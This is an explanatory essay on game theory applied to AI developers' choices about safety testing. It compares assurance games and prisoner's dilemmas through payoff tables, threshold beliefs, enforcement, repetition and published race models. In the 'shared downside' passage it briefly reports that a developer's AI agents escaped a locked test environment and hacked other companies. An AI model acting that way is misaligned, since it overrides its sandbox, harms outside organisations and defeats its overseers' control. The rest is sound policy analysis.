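# Assurance games and common knowledge of intentions in cooperation between AI developers

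## What is an assurance game?

An assurance game is a situation in which each participant prefers to cooperate if the others do, and prefers not to if they don't. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Each participant most prefers that everyone cooperate. They can still fail to do so, because someone who doubts the others has a good reason to hold back, and so do the others if they suspect that doubt.

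Companies that compete to build the most capable AI models (developers) may face a choice of this kind over safety. A developer may be willing to test a new model thoroughly, and to withhold it when a test goes badly, if its rivals do the same. If they don't, the developer loses customers by being cautious, and its rivals' untested models reach the public anyway. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a paper that models such slowdowns, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run rival firms, soon voiced their support. These statements give each of them only limited reassurance about the others, because a person can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still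 speed up if he expects the others to.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, say that companies in a development race cooperate if they maintain some acceptable level of investment in responsible development. That includes testing systems for safety and being willing to delay a release until the company has established that it is safe enough. They warn that this doesn't mean an end to competition, since companies that all test properly can still compete in research. In this narrow sense, two developers cooperate if both do adequate safety testing. Safety testing here means the checks a developer runs on a model before and during its use, and the delays or changes it accepts when a check fails.

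### Two developers, two choices

Suppose two developers are about to release a model each. Each can test fully or cut testing short, and must choose without seeing what the other does. In the table below, which is used as an example throughout, the first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

| | B tests | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
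| **A cuts** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are invented and represent how much a developer values each outcome, counting everything it cares about, which may include harm to the public as well as revenue. If both cut, neither gains a lead, and both end up with riskier models than they wanted. Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom on safety in the same way, with companies holding about the same positions they would have held anyway but with more dangerous systems. If only one cuts, it gets to market first but risks an accident and the blame for it, so it gets 3, a little less than from joint testing. The developer that tested alone has paid for the tests and lost the market, so it gets 0.

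A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. It is a Nash equilibrium for both developers to test, because one that switched to cutting would drop from 4 to 3. It is also a Nash equilibrium for both to cut, because one that switched to testing would drop from 2 to 0. If one tests and the other cuts, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because either developer would gain by switching alone.

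### How sure must a developer be?

Since the table has two equilibria, a developer can't work out what to do from the payoffs alone. It also needs a belief about its rival. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the rival's testing, and weight each payoff by how likely it is:

- testing pays 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- cutting pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Testing is the better choice when 4*p* > *p* + 2, that is, when *p* is above 2/3. This 2/3 is the threshold belief, the lowest probability of a rival's cooperation at which cooperating is one's own best choice. (At exactly 2/3 the two choices pay the same. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each developer chooses at random and tests two times in three.)

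The threshold is quite high. A developer that thinks its rival will test with probability 60% expects a payoff of 2.4 from testing and 2.6 from cutting, so it cuts, even though it thinks its rival is more likely to test than not. Its rival makes the same calculation, so each has to guess what the other is guessing. This makes common knowledge relevant. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

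The 2/3 threshold depends on how much a developer loses by misjudging its rival. A developer that tests when its rival cuts gets 0 instead of 2, so it loses 2 through misplaced trust. A developer that cuts when its rival tests gets 3 instead of 4, so it loses 1 through misplaced suspicion. The threshold belief is the loss from misplaced trust divided by the sum of both losses, 2/(2 + 1), and the same formula works for any assurance game.

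Both developers prefer the equilibrium in which both test, since each gets 4 there and only 2 when both cut. Game theorists therefore call it payoff-dominant. But the equilibrium in which both cut is risk-dominant. In a symmetric two-player game like this one, that means cutting is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to test or cut (*p* = 1/2). For that player, the expected payoff is 2 from testing and 2.5 from cutting.

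Theorists have not agreed on whether payoff dominance or risk dominance should determine which equilibrium players choose. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined both, proposed in 1988 that rational players would settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995. The philosopher Brian Skyrms draws a pessimistic conclusion from the models in *The Stag Hunt* (2001). If a large population gradually adopts whichever strategy has been most successful, with a small chance of random changes, it spends almost all its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium. Skyrms also points to laboratory evidence that people sometimes take the risk and cooperate, so risk dominance should not be read as a forecast.

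### The dilemma version

Suppose the payoffs stay the same, except that a developer gets 5 instead of 3 when it cuts testing and its rival doesn't, perhaps because whoever releases first keeps most of the customers for years.

| | B tests | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A cuts** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Testing still gives 4*p*, but cutting now gives 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 2, which is larger by 2 − *p*. Since *p* can't exceed 1, cutting is better by at least 1 whatever the developer believes about its rival, even if it is certain the rival will test. The only remaining equilibrium is for both to cut and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 4 each would get if both tested.

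This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to neither cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces it to an experiment in early 1950, in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to make the idea easier to follow. The table with the 5 is the dilemma version of the standing example.

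The two games have similar tables but different motives for defecting. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a study of why states arm even when they would rather not, Jervis (1978) says that players in a prisoner's dilemma have offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect. In the running example, fear is the only reason to cut testing, and good evidence that the rival will test removes it. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a player can also gain by cutting testing while the rival tests, so the same evidence alone changes nothing.

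An assurance game turns into a prisoner's dilemma gradually as the payoff for cutting alone rises. If that payoff is 3.5, the threshold belief is 80%, and at 3.9 it is about 95%. At 4 a developer needs complete certainty even to be indifferent, and above 4 there is no threshold. Two people who agree on the general picture can therefore disagree about which game it is because they differ over one payoff. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes such a disagreement at an October 2026 meeting on whether to let AI systems build their own successors, run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. Some attendees said that framing the choice as a prisoner's dilemma was inaccurate, and in Conitzer's own analysis the answer depends on the numbers one assumes.

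Writers on AI often speak of a "collective action problem", a term Askell and colleagues deliberately use loosely. Their definition requires only that each party do better by defecting given what it expects the others to do, while a stricter one requires that defecting be better whatever the others do. Their definition covers the dilemma version, and also the standing example whenever the two developers distrust each other, so the term alone does not distinguish the two games.

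### Hunters, savers and states

In Rousseau's story, men hunting a stag all understand that each must keep to his post, but any of them will chase a hare without scruple if one passes within reach. Skyrms gives a hare a value of 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag a value of 4, and a man who hunts stag alone nothing. The threshold belief is therefore 3/4, meaning that a hunter does better hunting stag only if he thinks the probability that the other will do the same is above 3/4. Skyrms also allows for a variant in which hunting hare is worth a bit more when the other man hunts stag, because there is less competition for the hare. The standing example follows this variant, with a payoff of 3 for cutting alone and 2 for cutting together.

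The term "assurance" comes from economics. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, contrasted two many-player games while studying how much a society should save. Hammond (2008) gives a clear account of both in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. In what Sen called the isolation paradox, a many-person prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. In the assurance problem, cooperating is a player's best choice if and only if all the others cooperate, so each player needs enough confidence that the others will.

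The more developers there are, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will test. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand can't. Suppose five developers face the payoffs of the standing example, with "all four rivals test" in place of "the rival tests". Each developer then needs a probability above 2/3 that all four rivals will test. If the rivals choose independently and are equally likely to test, the developer must be more than 90% sure of each one, compared with 2/3 when there is only one rival.

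Jervis gives several reasons why someone might doubt a partner who wants the same thing. The partner might not understand the situation, might give in to temptation when the hare runs past, or might himself doubt a third member of the group. Voicing these doubts makes the problem worse, because the others then expect the doubter to defect and have more reason to defect themselves. Cooperation between states is harder still because leaders change and a government can't bind its successors. AI developers seem likely to have the same problem, since their boards and investors can replace a chief executive.

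Jervis also listed what makes cooperation likelier, and more than forty years later Askell and colleagues gave AI companies nearly the same list under new names. One item is trust, which in the standing example is *p* itself. The other four are the four payoffs, and each of them moves the threshold:

| Change to the standing example | Askell and colleagues' term | New threshold belief |
|---|---|---|
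| Both test: 4 becomes 5 | Shared upside | 1/2 |
| Testing alone: 0 becomes 1 | Low exposure | 1/2 |
| Cutting alone: 3 becomes 2 | Low advantage | 1/2 |
| Both cut: 2 becomes 1 | Shared downside | 1/2 |

Changing any single payoff by one point in the right direction lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2, where cutting is no longer strictly risk-dominant. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited, which corresponds to the payoff for cooperating alone, contributes most to the problem. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today may chase the hare even if he trusts his companions, while a well-fed hunter can wait and see what they do. By the same reasoning, a developer that could survive losing one round of releases should find it easier to test first than one about to run out of money.

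### Agreements with and without an enforcer

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party wants to keep it, even without an outside penalty, as long as it expects the others to. In the standing example, two developers who agree to test have a self-enforcing agreement, because a developer that breaks it while the other keeps it gets a payoff of 3 instead of 4. Skyrms quotes Hume's example of two men who row a boat together "tho' they have never given promises to each other". If either man stops rowing, the boat goes nowhere and he is worse off himself.

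Self-enforcement helps developers keep an agreement but doesn't help them reach one. The bad equilibrium is also self-enforcing, since if both developers cut, neither wants to change course alone. An agreement also stays self-enforcing only as long as the payoffs hold. If a new market opens and cutting alone becomes worth 5, the game turns into the dilemma version, and each party has a reason to break the agreement.

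External enforcement means penalties or orders imposed by a body outside the agreement, such as a court or a regulator. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) draws a related distinction between informal, decentralized institutions such as norms and formal, centralized ones such as legal systems. Suppose that in the dilemma version a regulator fines every developer that cuts, without fail, by an amount *F* on the scale of the payoffs. The expected payoff from cutting is then 3*p* + 2 − *F*, and testing is better when *p* is above 2 − *F*. With a fine below 1, cutting is still the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine of 1.5 gives a threshold belief of 1/2, which makes the game an assurance game, and a fine above 2 makes testing the best choice whatever the rival does. An enforcer too weak to compel testing can therefore still make it the better choice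 for a developer that sufficiently trusts its rival to test.

Repeated dealings can have a similar effect without a regulator. Skyrms considers a prisoner's dilemma with a 60% chance of another round after each one, and allows only two strategies: always defect, or retaliate, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then always defecting. Two retaliators each expect a total payoff of 7.5. A constant defector expects 7 against a retaliator, so defecting is worse than cooperating in that case. But a retaliator expects only 4 against a constant defector, while defecting from the start would give 5. A player should therefore start by cooperating only if they think the other player is more than 2/3 likely to be a retaliator, the same threshold as in the standing example.

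## Are competing AI developers in an assurance game?

Whether developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on one payoff, what a developer gets for cutting testing while its rival tests. Nobody can look this payoff up, but we can reason about its parts: how much a developer gains by getting ahead, how much harm everyone suffers when someone cuts testing, and how much of that harm the developer counts as its own.

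### The gain from leading and the shared harm

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy research organization RAND, put the gain and the harm into one inequality. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. One country is certain to build AGI first and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives a smaller payoff *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both also lose an amount *c* when AGI arrives, representing harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

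A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The gain from leading, *g*, is therefore (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *g* is larger than *c*, a country does better by accelerating even if its rival keeps to the baseline pace, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *g* is smaller than *c*, a country prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it, but still prefers to accelerate if the other does, because it then incurs *c* either way. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and it has the structure of an assurance game.

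With these payoffs, the threshold belief is *g*/*c*. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that is cautious alone has a 25% chance of being first. Then *g* is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the shared cost is 3, the threshold is 2/3, as in the standing example. If the shared cost is 1.5, there is no threshold, and each country accelerates whatever it believes about the other.

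For companies, *c* has to be the harm a developer counts as its own, which may be much less than the harm it causes. Askell and colleagues give the example of biased software for assessing defendants before trial, which harms the defendants rather than the court that bought it. They also note that a company can't pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. They think the most likely reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear much of the cost of their failures.

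Competition further reduces how much of the harm each company takes into account. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a catastrophe at any AI company destroys what all of them stood to gain. Even so, each of the *N* companies in the model considers only 1/*N* of the hazard that its own speed adds.

The effectiveness of the tests also matters, because in a decision about testing, *c* is only the extra harm from cutting the tests. If the tests would have missed the dangerous behavior, *c* is close to zero, and a developer can be in a prisoner's dilemma over testing even though it fears AI in general.

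### The five factors today

Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation depends on trust and the four payoffs. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) summarizes their argument and gives examples from other industries. Today's AI developers compare rather badly with most of those examples.

Low advantage means that a company gains little by not cooperating when others do. A manufacturer that departs from the USB standard gains almost nothing, because its plugs won't fit most devices. An AI developer that skips some tests gains more, because its model reaches customers sooner and works just as well for most of them. Askell and colleagues point out that the temptation to skip tests is greater when the leading developers are close together, since saving a little time can then change who is ahead. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma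 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that downloadable Chinese models were closing the gap with American ones.

Low exposure means that a company loses little if it cooperates and others don't. When the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, a manufacturer could comply without worrying about rivals that kept using lead, because those rivals could no longer sell their products in the EU. A cautious AI developer has no such protection under the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because, as Gan notes, the accord sets no penalties.

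Shared downside, the harm that all suffer if nobody cooperates, offers better prospects. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear companies set up and funded a private body that inspects their plants. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". An incident like this should lower the payoff that developers expect if everyone cuts testing, provided the public blames the whole industry. If customers move to a competitor instead, that competitor gains from the incident.

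Shared upside is what developers gain together by testing, such as public confidence in their products. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and lists this among the obstacles to a slowdown. This dependence could also be a reason to test, since many investors would lose money if an accident destroyed confidence in the industry.

The remaining factor is trust. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had by then signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urges the American government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories come from several rival firms, so each firm has some evidence that people at the others share its worries. But they also write that no single company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", which gives little reason to think they expect rivals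 to hold back. Askell and colleagues warn that trust is not independent of the other four factors. If a rival has less to gain by cutting back on testing, it's more likely to test, and a developer that knows this has more reason to trust it.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

In some models of an AI race, developers skimp on safety even when they can trust their rivals to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 −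 *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so if *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses full safety. Safety therefore falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile. It rises with *μ*, because lowering safety then affects a team's chance of winning less than skill does.

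Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows all capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance of capabilities is safest because information gives some teams a reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to have a chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. There are exceptions. When capability matters a lot and teams know only their own, adding teams can reduce the danger, since only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. When enmity and *μ* are both low, teams that know all capabilities can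 be safer than teams that know only their own. These results concern knowledge of capabilities, so they don't show that developers would be safer if they knew less about each other's intentions.

In the case without information, if *μ* is below *en*, all the teams would be better off if everyone chose full safety. But even a team certain that the others would do so would lower its own safety level a little. The others would then lower theirs, and safety would keep falling in this way. This is a prisoner's dilemma spread over many small steps. Armstrong and colleagues propose that teams build trust and merge projects to reduce enmity, and perhaps make agreements that move them away from the equilibrium.

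Gan reaches a similar conclusion about speed. In Gan's model, companies choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable, and a head start improves their odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole race, before a company will accept the delay. (A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.) If one rule bound all three companies in the example, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. A company in a race would require 0.083, of which 0.075 is due to competition for the prize. If all three voluntarily pledged to keep to the slower common pace, each would gain by speeding up again, so the pledge would not hold.

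The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Gan assumes that a race at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a premise taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets how strongly the prize motivates companies so that they race that fast. The model therefore shows how strong this motivation would have to be to explain such a race, but does not measure how strong it is. Each company also chooses one fixed pace for the whole race, so none can slow down only for as long as the others do.

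Gan finds that if a rule makes every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety research instead of 5%, the companies respond by racing faster, so the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. Developers could fully comply with an agreement on safety effort and still lose part of its benefit by competing harder in other ways.

In another recent model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A developer's decision to race is therefore weak evidence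 that it expects to profit from the race. In the model, mergers, limits on resources and devices that commit firms to caution can each help in some circumstances.

### The case for an assurance game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, presents an argument for the other side that starts from how bad the worst outcome would be. In its model, two sides must each decide whether to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If neither builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it first and keeps control, that side gains *W* and the other loses *W*. With probability *q*, the first side to build it loses control, and both sides lose *D*.

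A side that builds alone can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. When *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), this is less than the 0 it would get if neither side built, and the game becomes an assurance game. The threshold is a 10% chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this point in reply to a commentator who thought mutual restraint made sense only if the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". That claim holds only if winning is about as good as doom is bad.

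Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach the same conclusion about a race between states, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. According to Gan's summary, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) likewise find that racing can persist when risk is low but not when it is high.

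Once the chance of doom passes the switch point, an agreement is possible but may still be hard to reach. The threshold belief in the essay's game is (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*), which is again the gain from leading divided by the shared harm. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side that puts the chance of doom at 12% must be 81% sure of its rival's restraint, while at 20% it need only be 44% sure. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more. On these numbers, they could be barely past the switch point or well beyond it.

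A reader of the essay disputed the nine-to-one ratio, objecting that doom "just kills everyone", while the winner might gain the resources of much of the universe for its own values, so *W* could be as large as *D*. The reader added that getting superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The essay's author replied that government officials probably don't think about this, but that the heads of AI companies very well might. The essay's ratio also applies to the decision whether to build superintelligence at all. The ratio for testing could be better or worse, because cutting some tests adds less danger than building superintelligence but also brings a smaller lead.

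Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes coordination so hard, leaving the payoffs aside. Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk, and all run companies that are racing to build it. They are rich, powerful and clever, and Grace questions whether they would really be unable to arrange a mutual pause, and work out how to police it, if they talked and decided they wanted one. China's leader would have to agree too, and Grace asks what would prevent them from talking to him or offering him something he wants.

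Grace's questions are a good answer to people who think "game theory" makes failure inevitable, but they apply mainly to an assurance game. If the four men each prefer joint restraint to racing alone, a conversation and some way to check on each other could be enough for them to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, they could have the same conversation and sincerely agree that a pause would be better, but each would still have a reason to break it.

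Repetition can turn even a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, as in Skyrms's example of retaliators and constant defectors. Askell and colleagues explain the change through the payoffs: retaliation lowers the value of cutting today, and the prospect of future cooperation raises the value of testing. With the same two strategies and a 50% chance of another round, the dilemma version gives these expected payoffs over all rounds:

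| | B tests until A cuts | B always cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests until B cuts** | 8, 8 | 2, 7 |
| **A always cuts** | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

Each developer now prefers to test if it is more than 2/3 confident that the other will. If the chance of another round falls to 1/3 or below, the dilemma returns. Some evidence suggests that people respond to each other this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a rival's choice in the previous round predicted a player's choice much better than the player's own previous choice did.

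Abraham and colleagues doubt that an ordinary repeated game describes a race to AGI, because the race ends when someone wins. In their repeated version, each round passes without AGI with probability *p*, and one act of acceleration leads both countries to accelerate in every later round. If the countries' payoffs before AGI don't depend on how fast either one goes, their formula implies that cooperation holds when *c* is greater than (1 − *p*)*g*. With *g* = 2 and *c* = 1.5, which made a prisoner's dilemma in a single round, cooperation holds as long as *p* is above 25%.

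That makes cooperation most fragile when the stakes are highest. While AGI seems far off, *p* is high and the threat of retaliation can deter defection. As AGI gets closer, *p* falls, and a developer that expects to win in the next round has little reason to fear retaliation. If everyone can foresee a final period in which cooperation fails, they may see less point in cooperating earlier. Abraham and colleagues keep *p* fixed, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

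### What do leaders' statements reveal?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Amodei both said they would prefer a pause if everyone paused. In July, Altman told reporters that pacing AI development as models grow more capable was "in everyone's interest". Such remarks seem to show that the leading developers are in an assurance game.

An executive who says he would prefer a pause if all paused hasn't shown that developers are in an assurance game, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a general race. In both versions of the example, joint testing gives 4 and joint cutting gives 2. Refusing to slow down alone is also consistent with both games, since a developer that tests alone gets 0 in either. Axios describes a situation in which everyone may be safer slowing down together but anyone who slows alone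 risks defeat, and calls it "the classic prisoner's dilemma", but the description fits an assurance game equally well. To tell the two apart, one would have to ask Hassabis or Amodei whether he would carry on if he knew that his rivals had paused and that they wouldn't find out, and few executives would say yes in public even if it were true.

Their companies' behavior doesn't show whether they are in an assurance game either, because developers in an assurance game also race if they distrust each other. Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that the race to build AI doesn't show that racing is in the companies' interest. Chess champions might likewise play chess at a tournament where all the prizes are for checkers.

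A chief executive's preferences also differ from his company's. Investors would gain directly from a lead and can lose only what they put in. Employees may care more about the harm, as the petition suggests, and a company that needs them can't ignore this. Governments can push in either direction. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the petition, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit, but they call this a worst case they don't find plausible and warn that treating companies this way can make it come true.

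The statements show only that several company leaders say they want joint restraint, and that some of them assign probabilities to catastrophe at which an assurance game is plausible. We don't know whether the companies would slow down too once a rival had done so.

The answer may also differ from one danger to another. Altman said that the July breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and he did not wait for his rivals to do the same. When a failure would hurt mainly the developer, testing can be in its interest whatever the others do, and the developer is then in neither an assurance game nor a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm falls on strangers, the developer may give it so little weight that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An assurance game is most plausible for disasters that would hurt every developer badly and that testing could prevent.

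### Mixed and mistaken games

So far both developers have had the same payoffs, but their payoffs can differ. Suppose developer A has the payoffs of the standing example, while B gets 5 when it cuts alone. B then cuts regardless of what A does. If A knows this, it cuts too, and both get 2. A would have cooperated if it expected B to, but learning more about B only confirms that B will cut.

A usually won't know which kind of rival it has. Since A needs to be more than 2/3 sure that B will test, it will cut if it sees a 1/3 chance that B does better by cutting whatever A does, even if every other kind of rival would certainly test. With four rivals, a chance of about 10% for each is enough, if A treats those chances as independent. A few developers that always do better by cutting, or even the suspicion that they exist, can therefore stop many willing developers from cooperating.

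Such differences could easily arise, because a developer well ahead may value the race differently from one behind, and developers may disagree about the danger. In the essay's game, with doom nine times as bad as winning is good, someone who puts the chance of doom at 20% is in an assurance game, while someone who puts it at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides have equal payoffs and see the same risks, and acknowledge that the strategies could change if either assumption failed.

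In a mixed game, only the unwilling developer's payoffs need to change. Penalizing B by more than 1 for cutting would make it prefer testing when A tests. A could also pay B to cooperate, though B would have to trust A to pay. If A gives B 1.5 whenever B tests, joint testing is worth 2.5 to A and 5.5 to B. Both do better than the 2 each would get if both cut, and neither gains by switching alone. Askell and colleagues mention this sort of redistribution for cases where the benefits of cooperation are uneven.

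Developers can also be wrong about which game they are in. If two developers with the payoffs in the running example each believe that the other has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, both cut and get 2. Each then sees the other cutting, as it expected, and has no reason to revise its belief. Grace worries that talk of an arms race has this effect, because people give up on coordinating with rivals they presume are immovably committed to winning. The opposite mistake is worse for the developer that makes it. If a developer tests because it wrongly thinks its rival has the payoffs of an assurance game, it gets 0 and the rival gets 5.

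A developer may even misjudge its own payoffs. Grace compares AI companies to cities racing their enemies to drag wooden horses through their gates, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. In RAND's model, a developer may think the shared cost is 1.5 when it is 3, and so race when it would do better to hold back if its rival did. Askell and colleagues note that when mistaken beliefs cause the problem, correcting them can solve it. Evidence of danger could then turn a perceived prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without any change in the technology or the market. Evidence that the danger is smaller than developers feared would have the opposite effect, and could undo an agreement they had been keeping willingly.

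## How can a conditional commitment hold without an enforcer?

A developer that is willing to test, but not alone, can tell its rival, "I will test if you test." This is a conditional commitment, a promise to act in a stated way if and only if named others do too. The "only if" also makes it a threat to cut testing if the rival does.

In the running example, both the promise and the threat are credible, because a developer does best by doing whatever its rival does, even if it has promised nothing. In the dilemma version, the threat is still credible but the promise isn't, because a developer does better by cutting even when its rival tests. The rival can work this out, so it has no reason to rely on the promise.

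### Repetition in place of a court

Suppose the two developers face the dilemma version again with each new generation of models. Like the players in Skyrms's example, each tests until the other cuts and then cuts forever, a rule game theorists call a grim trigger. Each developer values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *δ* of the same payoff now. This discount factor covers both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. A developer that thinks another round is 80% likely, and counts next round's payoffs at 90% of today's, has a *δ* of 0.72.

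If both keep testing, each gets 4 in every round, and the whole stream is worth 4/(1 − *δ*). A developer that cuts gets 5 once and then 2 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Testing is at least as good when

4/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 4 ≥ 5 − 3*δ*, so *δ* must be at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3. The numerator is what a developer gains in the round when it cuts alone, and the denominator is that gain plus the 2 it loses in each later round. If cutting alone were worth 9 instead of 5, *δ* would have to be at least 5/7, or about 0.71, and the developer with a *δ* of 0.72 would only just keep its promise.

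Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that a repeated game usually has a vast number of equilibria, so players still have to work out which one they are in. Always cutting is one of these equilibria, however patient the developers are. Cooperation that rests on retaliation can also be brittle. In one model they describe, news of a defection spreads from player to player through a social network. As conditions gradually changed, the largest group that could sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from everyone to no one.

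### Two promises that wait for each other

Even if two developers both sincerely promise "I will test if you test," their promises don't determine whether they test. They keep their promises if both test, and also if neither does. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) gives this example and others in which the promises can't both be kept. If one player promises to match the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. Similarly, two shops can't both keep a promise to undercut any competitor by $50.

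Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each commitment depend on the other's commitment instead of the other's action. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a lawyer whose type everyone knows. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward anyone else. Two flexible lawyers can therefore cooperate knowing only each other's type. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for a spouse than hiring a tough one or none, and is sometimes better.

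The lawyers' instructions have to be irrevocable. In the dilemma version, a client who could secretly tell a flexible lawyer the night before to be aggressive would do so. Real contracts often depend on each side's honoring them, but a court can usually enforce them. The lawyers solve the circularity, but something else has to remove the temptation. In the standing example there is no such temptation, so two unambiguous promises can be enough.

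### Going first, and going slowly

If each developer is waiting for the other to test, one can drop its condition and test first, where its rival can see it. In the standing example, the rival then tests too, whereas if A cuts first, the rival also cuts. A therefore tests, because it gets 4 if both test and 2 if both cut. In the dilemma version, the rival would respond to A's tests by cutting, and A would get 0.

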